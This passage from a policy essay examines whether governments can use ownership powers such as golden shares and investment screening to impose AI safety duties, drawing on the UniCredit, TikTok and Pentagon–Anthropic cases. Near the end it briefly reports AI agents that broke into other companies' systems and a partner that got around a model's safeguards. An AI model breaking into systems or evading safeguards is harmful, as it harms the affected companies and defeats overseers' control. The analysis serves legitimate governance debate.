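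Two days later, the European Commission criticized Italy in preliminary findings and argued that the Commission should have reviewed the conditions before Italy applied them, Fortune (2025) reported. UniCredit withdrew its bid on July 22, a day before the offer was due to close, and blamed the government. Economy Minister Giancarlo Giorgetti instead blamed resistance from the French bank Crédit Agricole, which owned more than 20 percent of Banco BPM.

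The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy that November, according to Euronews (2025), and no outcome appears to be public. UniCredit dropped its own appeal in April 2026. A source told Za and Fonte that government lawyers had given the bank the clarification it wanted, that it was not a threat to national security.

Ministers who accept the court's reading could use the same law to make an AI developer buy from Italian suppliers or keep jobs in Italy, which would be more popular than requiring it to delay a model.

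### TikTok's new owners

In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his administration negotiated a deal.

The deal closed in January 2026 and moved parts of TikTok's American operations into a joint venture, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026). Under the terms in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX would each hold 15 percent. ByteDance would keep 19.9 percent, affiliates of its existing investors would hold 30.1 percent, and other new investors would hold the remaining 5 percent.

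The venture licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. Oracle audits compliance with the security terms, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and an Oracle executive sits on the seven-member board. Oracle therefore checks a company it partly owns and helps run. It would lose money if it reported a breach serious enough to close the app.

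Critics allege that the administration favored its friends. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a political ally of Trump, and MGX used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a Trump family business to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. These connections are public, but nobody has published evidence that they determined who received a stake. TBPN Digest (2026), a news summary site, reports that the investors are paying the government a multibillion-dollar fee for arranging the deal. If that is right, the government had a financial interest in a sale that Congress had ordered for security reasons.

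The administration can answer that Congress, not the president, required the sale, few investors could afford it, and Oracle already stored TikTok's American data. An open auction would have made that answer easier to test. A government that forced the sale of a frontier AI developer would have the same difficulty, because many buyers with enough money are the developer's competitors or suppliers.

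### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on its models. The department had no stake in Anthropic, but it had leverage because it was a customer and could exclude the company from military supply chains.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department wanted permission for all lawful uses, and on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. CFIUS's powers are in a different part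 of the same act.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, relying on two laws.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Officials also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Thayer similarly defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military.

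Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It had also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue concerned the risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert a military system. The officials' reasons came from a four-page memorandum dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation, and the record did not show which milder measures they had considered. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close"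 to a contract.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might, even with good intentions, manipulate a product so that it fails. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so the department could reasonably worry about what the next one would refuse to do.

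The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, relying on the order of events. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract despite the company's years of safety advocacy, and acted against it only when the negotiations failed (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits its customer dislikes.

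The courts could reach different results on the two designations because the legal definitions differ, but they do disagree about why officials acted. Lin's ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

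This was capture if Lin is right that officials used a security power to punish a critic. If the appeals court is right, the department openly made a contested choice about military supplies. Either way, the government pressed a developer hard to remove limits that the developer considered necessary for safety.

An ownership power could add to that pressure. Suppose the government had held a golden share with a veto over Anthropic's releases. Officials could have refused to approve the next model until the company accepted all lawful military uses, even if the model had passed every safety test. Lawyers could challenge such a demand under CFIUS's rules, because a condition must address a risk that the foreign investment creates. They would have much weaker grounds under a share like the one in US Steel, which does not limit the president's reasons for refusing.

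Capture is also easier when officials hold an open-ended veto, because they can ask for unrelated concessions in exchange for approval. A law that only lets them order a specified test gives them little to bargain with, since the company can run the test and proceed.

### Which safeguards were missing

| Case | Published terms | Stated reasons | Court ruling | End date | Who decided or checks compliance |
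|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Yes | Mostly classified | None on the merits | None | The president, after CFIUS's review |
| Nippon Steel | Partly; the main agreement is confidential | Brief, with little evidence | None on the merits | For some duties only | The president and two departments |
| UniCredit | Yes | Yes, though some did not survive in court | Partly for the bank | For some conditions only | A cabinet with other plans for the target |
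| TikTok | Ownership and board, but not the full security terms | Yes, in general terms | Upheld the law, not the choice of buyers | None announced | Oracle, a part-owner, audits |
| Anthropic | Known through the lawsuits | A short memorandum | Two, with opposite results | None | The department that wanted the contract |

Published reasons were most useful when a court could compare them with other evidence. Lin could make that comparison because the law required a written finding and the lawsuit produced the officials' emails. In the Broadcom case, outsiders had a letter that mostly referred to secrets. Some secrecy is unavoidable in security cases, but a judge can read classified evidence in private, and officials can publish the rest.

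Courts often rule too slowly to settle a dispute over a takeover. UniCredit won part of its case 11 days before its offer was due to close, with the European dispute unresolved, and Broadcom dropped its bid two days after Trump's order. Deadlines like those in Belgium's energy golden shares would help, because they limit how long officials can hold up a company without giving reasons. But a model can become dangerous faster than a court can hold a hearing. A safety law could let officials stop a release immediately. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials published the test results and a judge could review them.

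An end date would also have made officials reconsider old decisions. None of the five cases has a date by which the government must justify the whole arrangement again. Italy left its conditions on Telecom Italia in force for years after the shareholder that prompted them lost control. Because AI safety duties are ongoing, a regular review would suit them better than a fixed expiry.

The choice of who holds the power is harder to fix. The president, the Italian cabinet and the Pentagon all wanted something from the companies besides security, and Oracle has a financial stake in the business it audits. An independent commission with its own evaluators would have fewer such interests, particularly if its members could not own AI stocks and the president could not dismiss them at will. If a government owned shares in the developers, a separate body would need to hold them.

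Even independent officials should not have an unlimited veto. The law could list the dangers that justify refusing a release and forbid officials to trade their consent for contract terms, investment or payments. A company that met the published tests could then go to court if officials demanded something else.

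## The argument for using ownership powers to impose safety requirements

Limits on ownership powers matter only if those powers can make AI safer. The argument that they can depends on five premises. If any of them is false for a particular safety requirement, the government can't secure that requirement through ownership.

1. The power reaches the developers that matter.
2. The law lets officials use it to set safety conditions.
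3. Someone can verify that the developer meets the conditions.
4. The holder of the power has the skill and the will to enforce them.
5. The developer cannot escape by restructuring or moving abroad.

### Reach and legal authority

A government that screens foreign investment could set safety requirements each time an AI developer takes on a new foreign investor. But developers can often avoid screening by selling shares without special rights or by listing on a stock exchange. This is less of a problem for golden powers, which a government can sometimes use without a foreign buyer, as Italy did when it set conditions on the rocket maker Avio.

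The second premise runs into legal limits in both the United States and Europe. CFIUS can address only risks that a deal creates, and the European Court of Justice rejected Portugal's vetoes because they had no clear criteria. A developer might also argue that the US Constitution protects its work as speech, a question American courts have not settled.

The best reply is that companies can agree to more than officials could order. Nippon Steel promised investments to get its takeover approved, and OpenAI accepted safety terms to complete its restructuring. This approach works only for developers that happen to need the government's approval for something else.

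### Verification, enforcement and escape

Officials can verify a safety test only if there is agreement on what the test is. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds no accepted way to measure whether people could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Definitions are also slow to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no agreed definition of an incident that companies must report.

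For some dangers, though, government testers can already produce useful numbers. On July 23, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a week after its launch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven.

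A contract could, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that completes the attack in more than half of its attempts. But nobody has a comparable test for loss of control, so the third premise holds for access to model weights and some cyber dangers but is much weaker for the rest.

Few governments have enough people to enforce such terms. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff at the EU's AI Office to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Enforcement may still be feasible because there are so few companies to supervise. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

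The will to enforce is harder to secure, because officials may want something else from the company, as the Pentagon did from Anthropic.

A developer could try to escape safety requirements by moving abroad or restructuring. Manus moved to Singapore and still could not escape Chinese officials. Moving would be even harder for an American frontier developer, because it would need to take thousands of engineers with it and would still depend on American chips and customers. Restructuring is much easier, and Cerebras and G42 did it during a CFIUS review by switching to non-voting shares. A golden share can block some of these routes, as US Steel's does by requiring consent for a move abroad, but a screening condition may lose its basis when the foreign investor leaves.

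### A worked example

Alder is a hypothetical American developer. Thousands of Americans own most of it, and none has more than 3 percent. A Gulf state's fund holds 8 percent in non-voting shares, with no board role and no access to technical information. Alder rents computers in a Japanese-owned data center in the United States. Alder's next model may be able to help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company's managers want to release it in a month.

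CFIUS cannot review the Gulf fund's stake, because the fund has none of the rights that trigger a review. It could have reviewed the data center if the Japanese company had bought an existing operator. In that case, it could have required the operator to protect stored weights, report break-ins and admit auditors. If the Japanese company built the site itself, CFIUS would normally have had nothing to review.

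Suppose Alder has issued a golden share with well-written terms. Under them, the company needs the government's consent to release a model, start a large training run, skip a test or cut its security budget. It must also report incidents and pay for outside audits.

Suppose Congress has copied Italy's present golden power law. The Gulf fund has no votes, so its stake falls below the 10 percent threshold. Officials could still stop Alder from transferring its weights to a foreign company, and they could have set security terms when the Japanese company bought or built the data center.

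Finally, if the government bought 5 percent of Alder's ordinary stock, it would be the largest voting shareholder, so it would have more influence than the same stake would give it in OpenAI or Anthropic. It could press for an audit or support different directors, but it could not order Alder to do anything.

| Safety requirement | Screening | Golden share, if Alder issues one | Golden power on Italy's present model | 5% stake |
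|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | No | Yes | No | No |
| Protection of model weights | Partly, if the data center's owner bought an existing operator | Mostly; it cannot rule out theft | Partly; it covers transfers and the data center | No |
| Incident reporting | Partly, for break-ins at such a data center | Yes | Partly, for the data center | No |
| Outside audit | Partly, for security at such a data center | Yes | Partly, for the data center | No, though the government can propose one |
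| Stopping a training run or release | No | Yes | No | No |

The golden share does so well only because the example assumes that Alder has issued one. Alder isn't for sale, wants no subsidy and has no charity to restructure, so officials have little to offer it in return for the share. Without a new law or an unusually willing board, every "yes" in that column would become a "no".

A yearly plan like the one Italy requires for 5G would fill most of the gaps in the golden power column. Giving the Gulf fund a board observer would change much less. It would let CFIUS review the fund's stake and limit what the observer saw, but the pathogen danger would still come from Alder's model, not the investment.

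### Equal risks, unequal duties

Now suppose another company, Cedar, is identical to Alder except that its Gulf investor has a seat on the board. Assume that each company's model has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and that Cedar's foreign director adds a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster through stolen weights.

CFIUS can review Cedar's investor. If it removes all the extra danger the investor brings, Cedar's risk falls from 2.5 to 2 percent, the same as Alder's, and the two companies' combined risk falls by only a ninth. Cedar now has a government-approved security officer and regular audits, while Alder has neither, even though it is just as dangerous.

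The difference is fair as long as Cedar's duties concern only the foreign director. It becomes hard to defend if officials also persuade Cedar to test for biological dangers. Cedar would then pay for the tests and release its models later, and Alder could take its customers. Cedar's managers could avoid this by asking the director to leave, though that would not make the model safer. Other developers would learn to avoid foreign directors.

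A better trigger for safety requirements would treat similar developers alike. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing the trigger on a feature of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so regulators could concentrate on them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending trigger to a threshold based on training compute. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Measuring compute also requires difficult decisions, such as whether to count failed training runs. A spending trigger could miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous biological model, though a law could cover such models separately.

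### When a penalty deters

A duty that applies to the right company can still fail if the company profits from breaking it. For a company that cares only about money, a penalty deters a violation when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

Suppose Cedar has promised to test each model for biological dangers, but would earn an extra $500 million by skipping the tests and releasing a month early. If the government has a one in three chance of finding out, roughly the chance of an inspection in any one year under American mitigation agreements, the penalty has to exceed $1.5 billion to deter Cedar. Suppose also that Cedar has $50 billion in yearly revenue and its foreign investor paid $2 billion for a stake.

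| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost to Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| The same as T-Mobile's in 2024 | $60 million | $20 million |
| Maximum under the EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| CFIUS maximum, based on the value of the transaction | $2 billion | $667 million |

Only the CFIUS maximum penalty exceeds Cedar's gain, and actual fines can be far smaller, as T-Mobile's was. Delay weakens a penalty further. If Cedar pays three years later and discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, the penalty needed to deter it rises to about $2 billion.

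Better inspection would help more than a higher maximum penalty that officials never impose. If the chance of detection rose to 90 percent, a penalty of about $560 million would be enough to deter violations.

These figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and employees who would refuse to hide a skipped test, all of which make cheating less attractive. They also leave out harm to other people. A pathogen could do far more damage than any company could pay for, so a government worried about one needs to stop the release beforehand.

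### Export controls, pre-release review and the EU AI Act

The US government has already stopped a release without using ownership powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026).

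The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used export rules that let officials impose a license requirement by letter, without public consultation. Those rules fit the transfer of model weights well. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Anthropic replied that the flaw exposed only a few minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell who was right.

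Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on June 26, and that worldwide access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards. The order was much faster than any ownership power, but it secured only one of the five safety requirements, and only in part. An export rule does not stop an American company from training a model, and a developer that could check its users' nationality could keep selling to Americans. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies.

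Ten days before the export order, President Trump had called for a gentler system in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models qualify, so Alder's model might escape review if its main danger is biological. The framework also leaves out openly available models and was never meant for Chinese developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

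The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that developers can hardly refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 when asked, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The center worries that a president could use this secret process to hold back one company while approving a rival in which his family had invested. An open-ended golden share carries the same risk of capture.

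The EU has the most complete set of direct powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a model off the EU market, whoever owns the developer. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

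The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks. Christoph explains that a developer can offer commitments during formal talks and that the Commission can make them legally binding. These binding commitments resemble a mitigation agreement, except that they don't depend on a foreign investment.

The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but its listed measures do not include stopping a training run in the United States. It is still deciding how to respond to the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other companies' systems. Formal investigations could begin in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

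American developers have proposed direct rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal law on weight security, incident reports and yearly outside audits, with compulsory testing by CAISI once it has enough expertise. But under this proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead with one if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan notes that Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

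The two companies therefore accept four of the five safety requirements in some form but disagree about the fifth, the power to stop a release. If Congress passed either plan, ownership conditions would add little on testing, reporting and audits. They could still be useful for stopping a release under OpenAI's plan, or for keeping a foreign director away from technical secrets.

### Partial state control and open ownership

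Some researchers expect the United States to take control of frontier developers gradually, which they call soft nationalization. The government might begin with reporting rules, then place permanent inspectors inside companies, as it does at nuclear plants. It could later require approval for large training runs or appoint directors. The researchers think it would take over a company completely only as a last resort, because a takeover would be very expensive and the country might lose its technical lead. They offer this as a forecast and do not recommend it. The government's control over releases in 2026 fits the forecast, though the government has no directors at the leading developers.

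Others do want more state control, but of different kinds. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in large companies and argue that critics overlook their civic benefits. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for a power to shut models down. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Unlike a small stake, a power to stop a model would have helped with Alder's pathogen problem.

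The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep ownership and safety rules separate. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments. One country might own up to 20 percent of a company. The home government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreign shareholders to sell, but it could still block unsafe products and halt development until the company met safety standards.

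Governments screen foreign investors because they might be dangerous, but Bostrom thinks foreign investors could make the world safer. A rival country that expects to share in the leading company's profits has less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover.

Bostrom also argues that open ownership would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He puts worldwide stock ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because they are only 4.2 percent of the world's population. The comparison is useful for profits but less useful for control. At Anthropic, for example, public shareholders cannot outvote the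 founders.

His plan would make some safety requirements harder to enforce. He suggests a company could keep some data centers and model weights abroad to discourage a government takeover. Thieves would have more places to steal the weights from, and the company could more easily continue a training run that its home government had ordered it to stop. He also suggests giving several countries digital keys that would let them jointly shut down American data centers if the United States broke its promises to investors. Those countries could also threaten a shutdown in response to an American safety order they disliked.

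Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. Daily oversight would then resemble soft nationalization, even though private and foreign investors would still own the company.
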